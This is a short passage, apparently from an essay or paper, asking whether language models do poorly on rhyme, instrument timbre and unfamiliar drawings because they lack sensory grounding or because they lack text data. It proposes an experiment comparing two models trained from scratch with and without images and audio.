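Rhyme is a less clear case. Open text models did badly at judging whether words rhyme, possibly because they were never trained on speech. But pronunciation can be written in phonetic symbols, as it is in pronouncing dictionaries. If extra training on such a dictionary fixed the problem, the cause would have been too little pronunciation data in the original training text.

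Missing grounding is a more plausible explanation for models' difficulty with timbre, since words such as "nasal" and "reedy" describe an instrument's sound only roughly. But the cause of their low agreement with human ratings is still uncertain, because detailed written comparisons of instruments might also improve that agreement. Training on images could also explain why Claude recognises unfamiliar drawings from code better than Llama does, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell.

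A fairer experiment would train two models from scratch on the same text and also give one of them pictures and recordings. Both would answer the same written questions about bar lengths, program outputs, new visual illusions and the sounds of instruments. If the model with pictures and recordings did better on illusions and instrument sounds but not on bar lengths or program outputs, the most likely explanation would be the other model's lack of sensory data.
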